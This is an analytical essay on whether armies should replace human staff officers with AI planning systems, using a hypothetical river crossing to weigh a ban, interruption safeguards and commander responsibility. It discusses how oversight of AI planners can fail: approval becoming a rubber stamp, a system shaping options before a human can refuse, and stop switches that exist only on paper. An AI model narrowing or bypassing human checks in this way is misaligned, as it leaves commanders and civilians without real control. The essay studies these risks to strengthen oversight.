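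If an AI planning system chooses the depot, the hour and the area in which the drone may strike, humans no longer make the decisions this defence relies on. The Dutch advisers themselves described a fully autonomous weapon as one that would carry out the entire targeting process, from setting the military objective to choosing the time and place of its use. An AI planning system connected to an autonomous drone comes close to that description. The Dutch government has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2022, when ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) told parliament that the ban's main purpose was to preserve human judgement.

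A commander's approval of a machine's plan does not guarantee meaningful control, though defenders of machine planning can cite that approval in reply. The AIV and CAVV accepted that commanders need not gather information themselves, and that sensors and computers often supply it. But they also wrote that an operator who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, does not exercise meaningful control. A commander who approves a plan that nobody in the headquarters could have written is somewhere between these cases. He has far more information than the operator, but all of it may come from the system that wrote the plan.

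A more serious limit is that the argument only works against people who think humans exercise control through planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, reject the Dutch approach as too permissive, especially where a weapon searches for targets among civilians. They would normally require a human to choose the target, though they would let a program suggest the options. A planning system that gives a commander three targets to choose from could meet that standard.

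They make one concession that depends on human planning. For targets that people have selected in advance, they would let the weapon do the selecting during the mission, with a human who only confirms that nothing relevant has changed. They justify this by saying that humans have already made the targeting decision, which would not be true if software had made it.

The planning-stage argument therefore supports banning the combination of software that plans an attack and an autonomous weapon that carries it out. The ICRC already wants to rule out one version of this, in which decision-support tools feed target recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. The argument gives much less reason to ban the planning system if a pilot flies the mission and can call it off.

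### The staff as a check on the commander

Staff officers can also oppose a commander. An officer who thinks a strike is wrong can object in a meeting, refuse to write the order, or report the commander afterwards. To push an unlawful strike through the full staff at the river, the commander would need the intelligence officer to accept the target, the lawyer to keep quiet and the operations officer to issue the order. In the small headquarters, the commander needs the consent of only four people, and perhaps none of them has studied the village.

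A larger group may also notice more. Suppose three officers each have an even chance of missing the report that families have moved in. If they work independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. If a single system writes all three estimates and omits the report, all three will be wrong. The ICRC warns that when several decision-support systems contribute to one process, an error in one can spread through the whole process. Officers who share a headquarters and a commander are not fully independent either, so the real advantage of a staff is smaller than in this example.

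The historical evidence on whether officers use their power to object is mixed. After American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson reported the killings the same day. Officers in the division's chain of command suppressed the information. The Army opened a serious investigation only after a former soldier, Ron Ridenhour, wrote to members of Congress a year later. Individuals with no staff role exposed a crime that a headquarters staffed by people had helped to hide.

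Human Rights Watch cites a more recent case from +972 Magazine, which reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to nominate suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as targets. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, and in many cases confirmed only that the target was male. One officer described adding nothing but a stamp of approval. They evidently did little to check the system, but outsiders know how the reviews worked because some of the officers talked to a journalist.

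Software might do some of this better than human staff. It has no career to protect, and a developer could make it record every discarded option, refuse certain orders or copy its warnings to a higher headquarters. Shany and Shereshevsky point out in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that commanders may also rely too much on human intelligence officers, and that soldiers can face pressure from their peers to break the law.

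However, a log is useful only if someone who understands the plan reads it, and a system's refusal lasts only until someone changes its settings. The chain of command that wants the strike will probably control those settings. Other people can still refuse, such as the pilot who flies to the depot, but a pilot sees only part of the plan and may never learn that a less harmful option existed.

This is a good reason to keep several people in a headquarters who have their own sources of information and can speak to someone above the commander, but it does not show that an army needs all fourteen planners. A lawyer and an intelligence officer who are willing to object would be a better check on the commander than a large staff that never objects.

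### The freedom to hold back

Most objections to autonomous weapons would weaken if the weapons became better than soldiers at following the law. Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, raise one that would still apply. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier can spare an enemy out of pity, on moral grounds or for no reason he could explain. Their example, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is George Orwell in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running and holding up his trousers with both hands, and did not feel like shooting him.

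An autonomous weapon would remove the freedom to hold back at the moment of attack. If every such weapon used all the force the law allows, war could become more destructive even though each strike was lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky also connect this freedom with human dignity, because it means a person's death is never completely settled in advance.

They concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might still be justified, and that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

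Shany and Shereshevsky say that the argument does not apply directly to tools that support human decisions, so it cannot simply be extended to machine staffs. A commander who follows a recommendation has chosen to follow it and could have refused. Shany and Shereshevsky think this formal ability to choose distinguishes such tools from autonomous weapons, even if the commander is under pressure or automation bias makes refusal unlikely.

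The small headquarters at the river meets that standard, because the commander can find nothing wrong with the top-ranked plan and still decide not to attack the depot. The argument would apply in full only if the system issued orders to autonomous weapons without a person approving each attack.

A weaker version does apply to planning, because staff officers also hold back when they decide what to propose. Suppose destroying a barracks of young conscripts near the river would be lawful and slightly useful. A human planner might never suggest it. A system that looks for every lawful way to improve the plan would list it, and the commander would have to reject it explicitly, perhaps along with thirty similar targets that day. Shany and Shereshevsky mention the related danger that AI tools for identifying targets could greatly increase suffering in a war if nothing stops a force from attacking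 every target they identify.

Still, a commander could instruct the system to exclude the barracks, or any target that brings only a small advantage. The weaker version of the argument supports having people set such limits on planning systems, but it is not enough to justify a ban.

### Weighing lives against military advantage

A proportionality judgement compares civilian harm with military advantage, but the two have no common unit. This is a problem for any system that ranks plans by a single score.

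Suppose the system at the river compares the depot strike with a slower plan that leaves the village alone. The strike would get the division across 12 hours sooner but is expected to kill three civilians. To rank the plans, the system needs a value for each death, measured in hours of delay. The strike ranks first only if that value is below four hours. At two hours per death, the strike scores 12 − (3 × 2) = 6, compared with zero for the slower plan, and at five hours it scores 12 − (3 × 5) = −3.

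More data on bridges, bombs and houses would improve the estimates of 12 hours and three deaths, but it would not determine whether a life is worth two hours or five. A developer may have set that number years earlier, or a model may have learned an equivalent in training without anyone writing it down. Either way, the ranking depends on a judgement about lives that the commander may not know about. The ranking also leaves part of the legal question open, because even the top-ranked plan may be disproportionate.

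The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to "machine processes". The paper does not cover decision-support systems, but the ICRC takes the same position on those in its UN submission. It accepts that computers may estimate civilian casualties, as they already do in some armed forces, provided the commander treats the estimate as one source among several.

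*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disputes the claim that only people may make legal assessments. In his reading, Article 57 requires planners to verify targets but does not restrict the tools they may use. He adds that technical and legal tasks are hard to separate. A sensor that matches an object to a stored profile with a required level of confidence already does part of the verification. He argues that the law requires human involvement if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than a machine, but that otherwise a capable enough system could perform the whole task.

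States have not settled the question. In June 2026 the draft text in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, this could mean either that a person must make the assessment or that a person must only be accountable for it.

Even Sari treats proportionality as a harder case than verification. He reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not sophisticated enough to make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. But the works he cites in support were published between 2016 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about the models that armies are adopting now. A ban based on AI's weaknesses would also lose its justification as AI improved.

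A more durable reply from supporters of a ban is that someone must still choose how to weigh hours against lives, however good the model is. A commander should therefore not accept a ranking that hides this choice. But the system could show the hours and the expected deaths separately and leave the weighing to the commander. It could also keep the discarded plans available, so that a lawyer could look for one that spares the village. The proportionality argument is therefore strong against software that makes the final judgement or hides the weighing in a ranking, but weaker against software that prepares the options.

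### How wide a ban would be

A prohibition could cover all replacement of staff, only replacement in planning attacks, or only certain named roles. At the river, these would have different effects:

| Scope of the ban | What people must still do, or be able to redo in time | What the army may hand over completely |
|---|---|---|
| All replacement | Every estimate, the wargame, and the orders for both the strike and the crossing | Nothing |
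| Planning attacks | Verifying the depot, comparing ways to silence the guns, choosing the bombs and the hour | March tables, fuel, bridging and medical support for the crossing |
| Named roles, such as legal adviser and intelligence officer | The legal advice and the assessment of the target | Everything else, including the design and ranking of options |

One clear advantage of banning all replacement is that nobody has to decide where attack planning begins. The ban would automatically cover the estimate that ruled out the northern road, even though it looked like routine logistics when the staff made it. But the division would also have to keep enough officers to redo its fuel tables and plan its field hospitals by hand. Concerns about proportionality and restraint do little to justify keeping them. The argument that staff act as a check on command supports it slightly more, since a supply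 officer may also object to a strike, but a few independent officers would provide most of that benefit.

The arguments better support a ban limited to attack planning. The small headquarters could still use its system to organise the crossing, but its officers would need the skill and time to rework the strike when the families arrived. Four people might manage this for one depot but probably not for forty targets a day, so the ban would also limit how many attacks a small headquarters could plan.

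The northern road is the difficult case for this narrower ban, because a logistics estimate ruled it out before anyone had planned an attack. Drafters could partly address this by requiring officers to be able to redo any estimate that rules out an alternative to an attack. A logistician would then have to check the northern road, but not the fuel for every truck on the southern road.

Reserving named staff roles for humans would be the least demanding approach and the easiest to draft. The Protocol already requires legal advisers to be available, and a ban could build on that duty by requiring a human adviser to review each planned attack. In the river example, the lawyer would ask who lived in the village, and the intelligence officer would verify the depot independently.

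The officers may keep their titles but lose their work, like the officer at the staff college. The rule would be stronger if the lawyer could search the discarded plans, and if both officers had to write their own assessments before reading the system's. They could then tell the commander to suspend the strike on the evening the families moved in. They might be unable to design another way across the river without the system, but the village would be safe while the division looked for one.

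## The case for allowing them with interruption safeguards

A ban keeps people in control by leaving staff work to them. Supporters of safeguards think an army can hand that work to software and still keep control, as long as people set limits beforehand and can stop the system. On this view, the four officers at the river must be able to restrict what the system plans, hold back its orders and switch it off, but they need not be able to write the plan themselves.

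The argument has four premises:

1. Human control depends on the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures, and not on who performs each task.
2. A plan harms nobody until someone acts on it, so people have a chance to intervene.
3. People who can limit, interrupt and deactivate a planning system have enough power over it.
4. An army can build and test these safeguards before it relies on the system.

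### The premises and their weak points

The first premise fits how commanders already work, since they rely on staff work that they cannot check but can overrule. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) similarly argues that command can secure responsibility for how a force uses its machines without constant direct control. But dividing control among several people can leave nobody in control. At the river, the developer chose how to rank plans, an officer loaded the data and the commander approved the result, so each can blame the others. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) lists "diffusion of responsibility" among the risks of highly autonomous systems. The premise therefore holds only if a named person has each of the powers it relies on.

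The second premise rests on a real difference between a plan and a weapon. Hours pass between the ranking of the plans and the strike on the depot, so the commander can still withdraw the order or the pilot can turn back. But Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University and want to keep the speed of AI, consider final approval a poor safeguard. They argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that by the time a system requests approval for a strike, it may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that limit the commander's choice. For example, once the bridging trucks are on the southern road, the commander can refuse the strike but can no longer choose the northern crossing.

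The third premise rests on the idea that a commander who can relieve an officer at any moment has authority over that officer even when the commander is not watching. In practice, though, commanders relieve officers when someone has noticed bad work and someone else can take over. A person with a switch to interrupt an AI planning system likewise needs a reason to use it and a way to carry on afterwards.

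The fourth premise is attractive because an interruption is easier to test than good judgement. An inspector can have a headquarters switch off its planning system and time how long it takes to produce the next usable order. The inspector has no comparable way to check whether a commander really thought about a target. Still, a headquarters that passes the test in calm conditions may fail when its officers have not slept and the enemy is jamming its radios.

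### Where states have written the idea down

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States developed in 2023, is the closest thing to an international safeguards rule for planning systems. States that endorse it should have safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Its description of AI includes generating recommendations and performing tasks "that remain purely in the digital realm", so it covers software that writes plans as well as software that steers a drone.

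The wording of the State Department's declaration on military AI became weaker during 2023. The February version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, says states should design systems with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehave. The final version includes deactivation only as an example of a suitable response. A state could therefore follow the final version while using a planning system that has no off switch, if it had another way to deal with failures.

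The Declaration is also not legally binding, as the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) explains. Forty-seven states had endorsed it as of November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). The United States drew it up under President Biden, and it does not bind his successor. The Trump administration's June 2026 memorandum requires "corrective action", which could mean switching a planning system off at once or retraining it the following month.

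The ICRC (2021) made a firmer demand, but for autonomous weapons, calling for binding rules that would ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". It argued that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. At the time, it noted, operators supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time and could override or deactivate them, so the rule would largely have preserved existing practice. In its 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC qualified the requirement with "to the maximum extent feasible" and added that weapons should be able to destroy or neutralise themselves where supervision and deactivation are not feasible.

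For decision-support systems, the same submission recommends that users review how the system performed after each use, and that armed forces have a process to "suspend or discontinue" it when problems appear. They should then modify, retest and review it before using it again. This kind of stop can withdraw a faulty system over days or weeks, but it would not by itself help an officer who learns that a plan is wrong two hours before it is due to start.

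The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also produced a deactivation clause. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, provides that states should ensure these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody could deactivate would still comply if it eventually destroyed itself. The draft also limits the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and bars the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. The draft applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a separate planning system.

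States kept negotiating the text. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged them to keep the detail in the measures on human control. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. South Korea's Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases on human control and protection had been dropped. The December clause is therefore better evidence of what governments were discussing than of what they accepted.

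Türkiye's reading of the new text is close to the first premise of the safeguards view. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said that references to control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier.

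The best-known stop rule for AI is a civilian one, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate, disregard or reverse their output and bring them to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". But Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's planning system would be exempt even if the same language model was subject to the Act when a hospital used it.

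### What is lost when the rule moves to planning

Deactivating a drone above a depot prevents its attack, but a planning system may be deactivated after the pilot has received the order and the trucks have started moving. A stop rule for planning must therefore also cover orders already issued, so the headquarters needs a current list of them and a way to recall each one.

It is also harder to know when to stop a planner. A weapon has clearly gone wrong when it leaves its permitted area, but a plan that overlooks the families in the village looks like any other plan, and the software may have done exactly what its developers intended with the data it had. The Declaration's criterion for stopping a system, "unintended behavior", fits a crash or a hacked system better than a plausible but mistaken estimate.

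The AI Act's "safe state" is also hard to define for a military planning system. A factory robot is usually harmless once it stops, but a division whose planning stops with half its soldiers across a river is in danger. Someone has to decide in advance what a safe halt means. It might mean that units finish any movement under way, hold their positions and cancel all strikes that a person has not reviewed again.

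Limits designed for weapons also have to be adapted for planning systems. An army can restrict a drone to attacking one truck, within two kilometres of a depot, between two and three in the morning. It can also restrict where a planning system may propose strikes, but the system's estimate about a road outside that area may make a strike inside it seem necessary. The nearest equivalent to a cap on a weapon's engagements would be a cap on how many attack plans one commander may approve. A cap of twelve in a twelve-hour day, for example, would leave the commander an average of one hour to review each plan.

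### A full set of safeguards

Some of the pieces already exist in separate proposals. The ICRC would restrict decision-support systems to tasks and contexts for which armed forces have rigorously tested them. Annett and Giordano want compulsory human checkpoints once an operation reaches defined escalation thresholds, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. A complete set for the small headquarters might look like this:

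| Safeguard | At the river | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on task | The system may plan the crossing and propose strikes on guns and depots, but not on power stations | Use for work on which nobody has tested it |
| Limits on area and time | It may propose strikes only near the crossing, and its authority lapses after 24 hours unless the commander renews it | Plans that outgrow the mission or outlast the facts behind them |
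| Human approval | No order goes out until a named officer has read and signed it | Orders that nobody has judged |
| Interruption | Any of the four officers can freeze the planning and recall orders when the patrol reports the families | More orders built on a false assumption |
| Deactivation | The commander can cut the system off from its data and from the units | Continued use of a faulty or hacked system |
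| Fallback | Officers have maps, a list of current orders and a prepared way to halt safely | A headquarters that cannot afford to stop |
| Logs | The system records its data, its discarded plans and every approval | Errors that nobody can trace and people who avoid blame |
| Rehearsed stops | An inspector switches the system off without warning during exercises | A switch that works only on paper |

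The safeguards depend on each other. Approval is of little use unless logs show the signing officer what the system discarded. Officers won't use the interruption switch if they fear what happens next, so they need a fallback and practice in interrupting the system. People other than the commander should also have the right to interrupt, because the officer who takes the patrol's call may be the first to learn about the families.

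Requiring approval only at escalation thresholds would take less time than requiring it for every order. Officers might let the system send fuel schedules by itself but require a signature for any attack or any movement through an inhabited place. However, the estimate that ruled out the northern road would not trigger such a checkpoint, so a safeguards rule would need the same extra check on such estimates that a ban on replacing staff in attack planning would need.

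Fallback matters most in the choice between safeguards and a ban. If it means that officers can rework the whole plan in time, the system has not replaced them by a functional definition, and a strict safeguards rule would have almost the same effect as a ban. If it means only that officers can cancel the strikes and hold their positions, an army may replace most of its planners. Supporters of safeguards who want their rule to permit anything that a ban forbids must defend this weaker fallback. They would have to argue that a force is still under human control if it can stop safely but needs a day or two before it can plan without its software.

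### Instructions fixed before the operation

If people cannot think as fast as the system works, they could do more of their thinking beforehand. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do while people cannot intervene.

The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, technical specialists and experienced operators. They run the system through simulated scenarios, slowing down fast ones, such as an automated cyber defence, until they can follow each decision, and speeding up slow ones, such as an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks, so that they stay attentive. The directive then lists the system's capabilities, the conditions in which it may operate, the permitted types of mission, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It also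 sets out safety procedures and the records the system must keep.

Devitt takes the model from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, in case they later become unable to decide. Devitt admits that extensive evidence shows these documents failing to achieve the outcomes that matter, because conditions change quickly near the end of life and few conversations cover all the possibilities. Devitt writes that militaries should take that record seriously, but that they have an advantage over doctors because they can confine a machine to functions whose results they can foresee. A directive would be invalid if the commander had received misleading or partial information when agreeing to it.

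Devitt wrote about autonomous weapons and vehicles, and does not endorse any particular use of them. A directive for a planning system could forbid any strike near houses unless an officer has confirmed within the past hour who is in them. At the river, this rule could save the families even if the patrol's radio message never reached the software, because an officer would still have to find out who was in the houses. A directive could also forbid the system to weigh hours of delay against civilian deaths in a single score.

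However, writing such a directive is itself staff work. In Devitt's scheme, the experts assess possible situations, compare ways of reaching the objective and decide on sequences of action, and the machine later matches what it senses to what they prepared. The army still does much of the planning, but earlier. This works for tasks that recur in similar form, such as defending a base against drones, but less well for a river crossing, where many of the problems will be ones nobody imagined. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

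### Command built into the software

Annett and Giordano also want human choices to come earlier, but they would build those choices into the system itself. Their proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), translates the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into constraints and weights that shape every step of the system's work, so it doesn't have to stop for permission each time.

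They describe the idea with a model from signal processing, in which a system's behaviour, A(ƒ), is a spectrum of frequencies. Low frequencies stand for what should rarely change, such as the aim of the operation and policy limits, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens or weakens each part, much as an equaliser does with recorded sound, and the result, S(ƒ), is what the system does. At the river, the weights might let the system reroute trucks around a blocked road within seconds but almost entirely suppress a sudden change of target.

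For now the model is more an analogy than a design. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a military decision, or how to turn an instruction to spare the village into a weight. They define S(ƒ) in the text as the system's realised behaviour, but use it in the caption to their diagram for supervisory constraints. They are working on a version based on fuzzy logic, which allows degrees between true and false, to represent control that people and machines share in varying proportions.

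The proposal answers its proposers' own objection to final approval, because the commander's priorities would affect which plans the system discards as well as which one it recommends. But it also moves authority from the moment of decision towards whoever sets the weights. A commander who chooses the weights and understands their effects has shaped all several hundred plans, but if engineers chose them, the plans reflect the engineers' priorities.

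SYNTHComm also only partly supports the case for a stop switch. In the April version, *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano included compulsory human checkpoints. In the Breaking Defense article a month later, they describe control that persists through the software's design even as direct human interaction decreases. An army that adopted only the later version could claim human control over a planner that nobody interrupts. Building the commander's priorities into the software would usefully add to the other safeguards, but it cannot replace the switch, because the software may apply those priorities faithfully to a village it has wrongly classified as empty.

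### What a ban would give up

Supporters of safeguards also argue that a ban would rule out AI planning even when it would produce a better plan than human staff, including some plans that would be better for civilians. The ICRC, which is cautious about military AI, accepts that careful use of decision-support systems could help commanders analyse information faster and more fully, and choose weapons that cause less incidental harm. It suggests that armed forces build tools to track where civilians are, or to recognise the emblems that mark protected people and buildings. The states that endorsed the Political Declaration likewise agreed to consider using AI to improve the protection of civilians.

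Most of these gains do not require replacing staff. A headquarters could use the civilian-tracking tool and keep all fourteen planners, which even a ban on all replacement would allow. The argument that a ban would sacrifice these gains holds only where the benefit depends on handing the system work that people could not redo in time.

For example, suppose the families enter the village at eleven at night, three hours before the strike. Without the planning system, four officers could cancel the strike, which would protect the village but leave the enemy guns supplied when the division crosses. The system might find a way within minutes to block both the road and the second track through the woods, sparing the families and many of the soldiers. A ban on replacing staff in attack planning would stop the commander from relying on the system unless his officers could redo its work themselves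 before two. A safeguards rule would let him use the new plan if they could check that it avoided the village and could still call it off.

A small army that has never had fourteen trained planners for each division, or a headquarters that has just lost half its officers to a missile, would face the same choice more often. Their alternative to a machine's plan may be a hurried human plan made without legal review or wargaming.

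But speed can cancel the benefit. The ICRC warns that faster military operations increase the risks of miscalculation and escalation for civilians and soldiers. People in the village are safer if the time saved goes into finding a plan that spares it, but they may not be if the time goes into approving forty strikes instead of ten, even if each plan is a little better than the one a human staff would have written. A safeguards rule that aims to protect civilians therefore needs the cap on approvals as much as the switch.

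## The case that existing law and the commander's responsibility are enough

A third group thinks neither a ban nor compulsory interruption safeguards are needed. The law already requires whoever approves an attack to verify the target, weigh the harm and call the attack off if the facts change, and they may face trial for failing to do so. On this view, it doesn't matter how many officers help plan a strike as long as a human commander answers for it. Russia makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks.

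The legal argument explains why armies may replace their staffs. Why they would want to is a military question.

### Why armies want smaller headquarters

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that today's military staffs still resemble those of Napoleon's time and are too slow. Armies kept dividing complex tasks into smaller ones, so headquarters grew large and top-heavy. Chinese doctrine calls for paralysing an opponent's decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes, and a staff that can't disperse and re-form might not survive the first attacks. Smaller staffs with AI agents could cut planning from days to minutes, which would help even an outnumbered force act first.

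The report describes three possible staffs, each drawing on the work of a different sociologist.

The Networked Staff keeps today's sections but shrinks them and gives each its own AI agent. The intelligence agent's estimate of enemy plans goes straight to the artillery agent, which checks ammunition stocks and drafts a fire plan. Officers review the agents' conclusions before the commander sees them. This puts a human check in each section but could slow the work, and the staff may fail if the enemy cuts the links between agents.

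The Relational Staff has the fewest people. Several clusters of agents, each covering every staff function, run complete planning cycles within seconds. A human "switcher", probably the commander, gives them different tasks and compares the results. One cluster might plan a defence while another plans to strike first. The switcher is the weak point, because they need enough experience to ask the right questions and would be an obvious target for the enemy.

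In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers develops a plan with a planning agent, adding what they know of tactics and military history. Operations agents adjust the draft to account for the units' condition, their supplies and the enemy's likely approach, then send their corrections back to the planning agent. The plan is never final, because the agents continue to revise it under the officers' guidance.

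To compare the three, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts, including US and Chinese doctrine, into Donovan, a platform made by the company Scale AI. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompts and had them score how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile and other precision strikes, and a landing. In winter 2024, three workshops of about ten experienced officers each discussed the models' answers. The average scores were:

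| Staff | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff because it scored highest overall and because they expect its feedback loops to help it adjust under attack. The Relational Staff did better in the landing, where defenders must time many actions precisely. The table lists the Adaptive Staff's overall score as 4.39, but its three results average 4.23, which would still put it first. The overall scores in the other two rows match their averages.

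These scores are weak evidence of how any of the staffs would perform, because language models rated descriptions of imaginary headquarters and no headquarters planned anything. The statistically significant differences show only that the models' ratings differed by more than chance would explain. The scoring also left out the present staff system, so it can't show that any of the three would improve on it. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and want the Pentagon to run years of wargames between rival designs, with annual reports to Congress.

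The Pentagon's chief AI office, which is now in charge of Agent Network, funded the study. Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, an AI supplier whose platform the study used. Both organisations have an interest in AI staffs. But the argument that large headquarters are vulnerable doesn't depend on the scores, and an army could accept it while doubting that language models are the remedy. In Military Strategy Magazine, Wilcox and Metcalf question whether these models suit planning above the tactical level, and whether agents that rely on them alone can handle the art of war as well as its science.

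Richards and Arrington want a more limited change that would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and keep most of the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. A smaller staff can disperse more easily and gives off fewer signals for the enemy to detect. But spare people help a headquarters survive a broken network or the loss of a section chief during a crisis, so Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try the idea in a pilot headquarters first.

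At the river, the proposal's division of labour would let software calculate ammunition and bridging loads while officers reconciled the results and answered for the order. This division is hard to apply to the northern road. The estimate that ruled out the road counts as information, but an officer who has to answer for it must know how far to trust it. If that means being able to redo the estimate, the headquarters needs more of its old staff than the proposal suggests.

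### The control a commander needs

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, gives the third view a legal definition of human control. Miller, a US Army lawyer, starts from the fact that commanders do not control every shot their soldiers fire. They answer for the whole operation, which they control through training, rules of engagement, and limits on where and when their forces may act. He therefore defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. For an autonomous weapon, this means that commanders must be able to do three things:

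- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces
- limit at least the area and time in which it operates
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

How much further control is needed depends on the weapon and the place. Miller imagines an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. A commander might lawfully use it on a stretch of road far from any town when traffic is light. Closer to a town, she might have to mark hospitals and crowded districts as areas where it may not fire. Inside a town, she might need a person to supervise it or approve each target.

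The same reasoning, applied to planning, would let a headquarters give its system more freedom in scheduling fuel than in planning strikes near houses. The commander would have to know the system's test record, including how often it overlooks inhabited buildings. A commander who knows only that the system is fast and usually right lacks the control Miller describes, as does one whose investigators can't find out why it proposed a strike.

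The third condition is harder to meet with a planning system because its mistakes are less visible than a weapon's. Suppose the depot strike kills three villagers, as expected, but the system had discarded a plan that would have killed nobody and got the division across just as quickly. The strike went as planned, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Miller's method of learning from failures would miss this mistake unless the headquarters also reviewed plans that appeared to succeed.

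### Extending or offloading the commander's will

Wood argues that a commander can stay in control without watching the system. He borrows the idea of "guidance control" from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. People have this kind of control over an outcome if the mechanism that produces it is their own and they can direct it in response to reasons. In Wood's thermostat example, the owner has guidance control because the owner chose the temperature, and the later heating and cooling carry out that choice.

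Some philosophers set a stricter condition, that the machine itself must respond to its user's moral reasons. Wood replies that this confuses control with good conduct. The owner whose sick colleague suffered had control and used it badly, even if the owner couldn't easily follow how the thermostat adjusted the room.

This fits the third view, since a commander who remains in control is still to blame. If the planning system at the river had no record that families had moved into the village, the commander may be at fault for not having arranged for someone to check, and he can't use the missing information as an excuse.

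But the thermostat's owner has already chosen the result, and the machine only works out how to reach it. The commander at the river may have decided only that the division must cross within four days. By Wood's distinction, the system extends his will if he has also set the priorities it uses for its ranking. If a developer set them, the commander has offloaded part of the decision, even though he signs the order. The same software can do either, depending on what the commander has thought about before he starts it.

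Wood also assumes that everyone involved acts in good faith and tries to obey the law. This is a reasonable assumption for asking whether control without supervision is possible at all, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to rely on such control, because rules also have to work for commanders who are careless or in a hurry.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that commanders should be responsible for AI in the same way that a US Navy captain is responsible for her crew. A captain can lose her command if her ship negligently hits another while she is asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that acts properly without her. In Filler's view, commanders exercise control over AI beforehand, through testing, legal review, operating limits and the decision to authorise a system. He calls the hope of stopping a weapon in mid-flight a fantasy.

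The captain, however, leaves trained officers on the bridge who can see the other ship and turn away, whereas a commander who has replaced his staff has fewer people on watch while he sleeps. Filler partly allows for this by requiring commanders to understand when a system is reliable, and by ruling out any system that people can't reliably understand in the situation where they want to use it. He opposes a ban on military AI, but this rule would keep quite a few planning systems out of headquarters.

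### The options the commander never saw

In the small headquarters, the system discarded several hundred plans and showed the commander three. Can he be held responsible for the system's decision to discard plans he never saw?

Commanders have always been in roughly this position. The fourteen planners on the full staff also dropped ideas before the briefing, some after a minute's talk over a map, and nobody would say this made the commander any less responsible for the order. He could ask whether there was a way to leave the village alone, and the officers who had tried the roadblock could tell him why it failed.

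Existing law gives the commander a reason to ask about the plans the system discarded. Miller explains that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. If the system has kept its discarded plans, they are available. Reading 300 of them at a minute each would take five hours, which is hardly feasible before a night strike, but asking for the quickest crossing that involves no attack near the village might take a minute. A commander who had time to ask this and didn't would struggle to show that he had taken every feasible precaution in choosing his method of attack.

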